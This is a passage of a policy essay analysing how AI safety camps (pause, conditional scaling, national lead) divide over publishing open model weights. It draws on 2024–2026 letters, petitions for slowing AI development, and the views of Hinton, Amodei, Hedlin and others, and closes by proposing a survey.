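Axios suggests that how a company makes its money also predicts its position. That explains Nvidia and other hardware companies well, but not why Anthropic stood apart from OpenAI and Google, since all three mainly sell closed models. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI and Google signed because doing so had no downside for them and looked good. If so, the signatures are poor evidence of what either company believes about safety.

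Independent researchers in this camp complain more about who applies the principle than about the principle itself. Özcan and colleagues want national institutes to develop the thresholds, and they write that people often treat openness as a goal in itself before anyone has shown that it is safe.

The conditional-scaling camp is therefore the easiest to predict. Nearly everyone in it would publish models below some level of danger and withhold those above it. But that is close to the camp's definition, and it doesn't tell you whether a particular member would have published Kimi K3.

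### Two ways to be ahead of China

The national-lead camp divides because a country can be ahead either by having the most capable models or by having the rest of the world use its models. Publishing weights helps a country spread its models but works against its lead in capability, since Chinese developers can download an American model as easily as anyone else.

The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, focuses on wide use. It begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared software now runs much of the internet and the American military's systems. Sriram Krishnan, whom Mowshowitz quotes with exasperation, said that "open weight models are how the U.S. wins on AI". Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, has publicly championed them. None of this shows what people worried about catastrophe think of open weights.

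Hedlin comes closer, because he starts from the safety problem. Writing on 24 September 2026, he accepted that users can strip an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model once it is released. He still thought an American ban would be a big mistake, because the rest of the world would go on downloading Chinese models, which might be more dangerous.

Hedlin thinks the United States is better placed than anyone to make open models safer, since it has many safety researchers and about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. It could remove dangerous abilities, develop safeguards that are hard to strip out, and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects negotiations to go better if both countries have frontier open-weight models, because each would then be limiting something it makes. If the United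 States had no open models strong enough to be covered by the rules it proposed, Beijing might see the proposal as an attempt to cripple China's industry.

He proposes three measures:

- The government would promise to pay American developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, take no shares in the companies, and spend tens of billions of dollars.
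- Government agencies that need to customise a model and run it themselves would give preference to secure American open models.
- Companies with the best closed models would consider selling "distillation rights", so that American open-model developers could legally train on their outputs.

The plan would help ordinary users most. A ministry in Kenya might well choose a safe American model over a less safe Chinese one if it were as good and as cheap. But a terrorist would choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards, and the Chinese models would still be available. The plan works against catastrophic misuse only if Chinese developers adopt the American methods, and nobody has yet found safeguards that survive a determined attacker.

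Distillation rights carry their own risk. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Attackers would gain little if American developers used purchased outputs only to catch up, but if those developers overtook the Chinese, attackers would get stronger models sooner and defenders would have less time to prepare.

Two Republican House committee chairs proposed a similar policy for a different reason. Their report of 20 November 2026, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, describes American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese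 models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

The chairs would restrict who may use certain open-weight models, but not who may publish them, so they could truthfully answer yes or no if asked whether they support restricting open weights. Because they are politicians and not safety experts, their position is evidence of what the national-lead view recommends in practice, not of how researchers divide.

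People who care about having the most capable models tend to favor the opposite policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American companies must guard their weights and research secrets much better, because China would otherwise steal them. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of guarding them. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, some people in the Trump administration lean against open weights out of hostility to China, but have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

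Amodei's greatest fear is also that an authoritarian government will get ahead, but in Anthropic's statement he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. He would respond by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping large-scale distillation, which he thinks puts Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. He and Hedlin disagree less about distillation than they seem to, because Hedlin wants closed-model companies to sell American developers the right to distill their models, while Amodei objects to foreign companies doing it without permission.

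The supporters of American open models may also change their minds. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, argued that nobody is really trying to ban open source, but that nation states won't tolerate open models above a certain level of risk. If he is right, the two halves of the camp disagree about the models of 2026 but would agree about some later ones.

### Camp against view

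The table places people and organisations by what they said at a particular time. The right-hand column is for anyone who has publicly argued against restricting publication, even if they would accept some limits.

| Camp | Keep the strongest models closed | Publish if tests show acceptable risk | Argue against restricting publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Elmore, September 2023 | | danielms, 2026 |
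| Conditional scaling | | Anthropic, July 2026; OpenAI, August 2025; Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI and Google, July 2026 |
| National lead | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Amodei, July 2026 | Hedlin, September 2026; House committee chairs, November 2026 (American models) |

OpenAI appears in two cells because it published gpt-oss after testing it and then signed the July letter. Amodei is in a separate cell from Anthropic because his reasons belong to two camps.

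The two empty cells are to be expected, given how the camps are defined. Pause supporters generally doubt that current tests can show a frontier model is safe, so they are unlikely to let tests decide whether it is published. Supporters of conditional scaling want tests to decide, so they are unlikely to rule out publication no matter what the results are. The right-hand column includes someone from every camp, which is the best evidence here that a person's camp doesn't determine their view on open weights.

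### Whether slower development means closed weights

Four days after the letter on open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures at the beginning of August, including those of Amodei, Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let countries and companies "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that AI was beginning to automate AI research while competition kept any company from slowing down alone.

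The employees' petition doesn't mention weights, and the signatories' employers had taken opposite sides on open weights. Altman called the petition "very important" and said OpenAI had helped with its wording, though he would not use the word "deceleration".

By September, company heads were calling for a slowdown more plainly. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal on 9 September. Three days later Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed that the pace should slow, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Three of the four ran companies, or divisions of companies, that in July had signed the letter supporting open weights.

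The two positions are compatible, though people who signed both documents may not have thought the combination through, or may have signed one of them for show. Suppose open models are three months behind closed ones, and an agreement makes everyone's progress half as fast. The gap in ability stays the same, but open developers now need six months to cross it, so defenders get twice as long to prepare. A slowdown that covers every developer therefore partly serves the same purpose as withholding weights.

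If the leading companies alone slowed to half speed while open-weight developers continued at full speed, the open developers would gain half a month every month and catch up in six months. They might slow down too, because some of their progress comes from copying the leaders. Still, any agreement to control the pace of frontier development needs to include the makers of Kimi and GLM, whether or not they keep publishing their weights.

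The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out that companies and countries would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement. Published weights make this harder once a model can do much of the work of AI research by itself, because someone outside the agreement can download it to speed up their own research, and the signatories can't switch it off. This is close to the level of ability at which Greenblatt would first turn against open weights.

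Supporters of pacing therefore have a good reason to withhold models that can automate AI research. They have no comparable reason to oppose releasing weaker models, and may even welcome it. Axios notes that if open models win, they could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving less money for the next training run. Greenblatt suggested the same effect more tentatively.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter supports both slower development and caution about open weights. It argues that any slowdown has to be collective and that attackers generally gain more from open models than defenders do. It gives separate reasons for each view, so a reader could accept one and reject the other.

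### Geoffrey Hinton's changing view of a slowdown

Geoffrey Hinton is a useful test because he has spoken about both questions over several years. In February 2024 he told a conference in Toronto that he hadn't signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because slowing down would not solve the problem. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he thought there was too much money in speeding up.

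At the same event, Hinton urged regulators to stop companies from opening their large models. He compared it to selling "nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. So at that time he rejected the pause camp's main demand but opposed open weights more strongly than most of its campaigners.

He later moved towards the pause camp. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that four other Nobel laureates signed it. A year later, according to Constantin’s *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026), he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

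Hinton's current view on open weights is less certain. In August 2026 he appeared at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Andrew Ng, who used to lead Google Brain. In Buntz's (2026) long account of the session, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Ng accused the leading companies of spreading fear to get laws against open-weight models. Li said the choice between open and closed models was artificial, and compared AI to nuclear physics, in which scientists publish papers freely while governments control the uranium.

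In that account, Hinton compared regulation to a car's steering wheel but didn't discuss open weights. He was also alarmed by University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses a language model to find a new security flaw wherever it lands. A company could stop a worm that relied on its service by cutting off access, but a worm that ran an open-weight model could carry on. Buntz doesn't report Hinton drawing that conclusion, however.

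The only account of what Hinton said there about open weights is an AI-generated summary in Performance Golf's *AI Researchers Advocate for Openness Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), which is a weak source. According to the summary, Hinton was sceptical of open-weight models but recognised that they were already widespread, and said the cost barrier to large models had fallen.

If the summary is accurate, Hinton sounds more resigned than in 2024 but hasn't changed sides. The remark about cost fits his Radio Shack comparison, since only a few organisations can afford to train a large model, and publishing the weights removes that obstacle for everyone else. The summary is a machine's paraphrase, so it can't support much more than this. The better sources show that Hinton opposed opening large models while he still thought a slowdown was hopeless, so his view on weights can't have come from joining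 the pause camp.

### People in two camps

Hendrycks also fits partly into two camps. His 2025 strategy with Schmidt and Wang focused on deterrence and competition between great powers, but in November 2026 he called for a pause in frontier training. He already wanted dangerous weights withheld in 2025, so he, like Hinton, seems to have held his view on weights before he called for a pause.

Amodei belongs to the conditional-scaling and national-lead camps, and since September he has also wanted a slower pace. He wants open-weight models tested because he fears misuse and misaligned AI, but he supports chip controls mainly because he fears authoritarian governments. Someone who shared only his fear of authoritarian governments could support all his measures against China and have no opinion on whether Meta should publish its next model.

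How powerful a person expects AI to become may predict their position on open weights better than their camp does. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested that most people who talk about open weights don't really share the AI companies' expectations, and so don't foresee grave risks such as AI-assisted pandemics. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees about most advocates of openness but thinks roon overstated the point. Mowshowitz thinks a person can expect AGI and support open weights up to a threshold, but can't sensibly want to publish the AGI itself.

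Greenblatt fits this correction, since he expects extremely powerful AI but thinks open weights will do more harm than good only once models pass certain levels of ability. People's expectations about AI may predict their views on the strongest future systems better than their views on the next release.

### How much a few statements can show

Anyone who looks for members of a camp on both sides will probably find some, even if the camp divides nineteen to one. The examples can therefore show that a person's camp doesn't settle their view, but not how closely the two are linked, and the link could still be strong. danielms is a single essayist, and nobody knows how many pause supporters would agree.

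The examples also favour people who write a lot and hold unusual views. A pause supporter who disagrees with the rest of the movement about open weights has more reason to publish an essay on them than one who quietly assumes they are bad. Organisations' positions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's signature, for example, may reflect the views of its lawyers, its investors or its researchers.

A small survey would do much better. Suppose 90% of pause supporters and 50% of the national-lead camp want the strongest models closed. If researchers picked 20 people at random from each camp, they would expect about 18 and 10 to say so. A difference that large would turn up less than 2% of the time if the two camps held the same views. The researchers would need separate questions about the pace of development and about a specific release, and they would have to let people choose more than one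 camp. Otherwise they would have to decide where to put Amodei and Hendrycks, and the result could depend on that choice.
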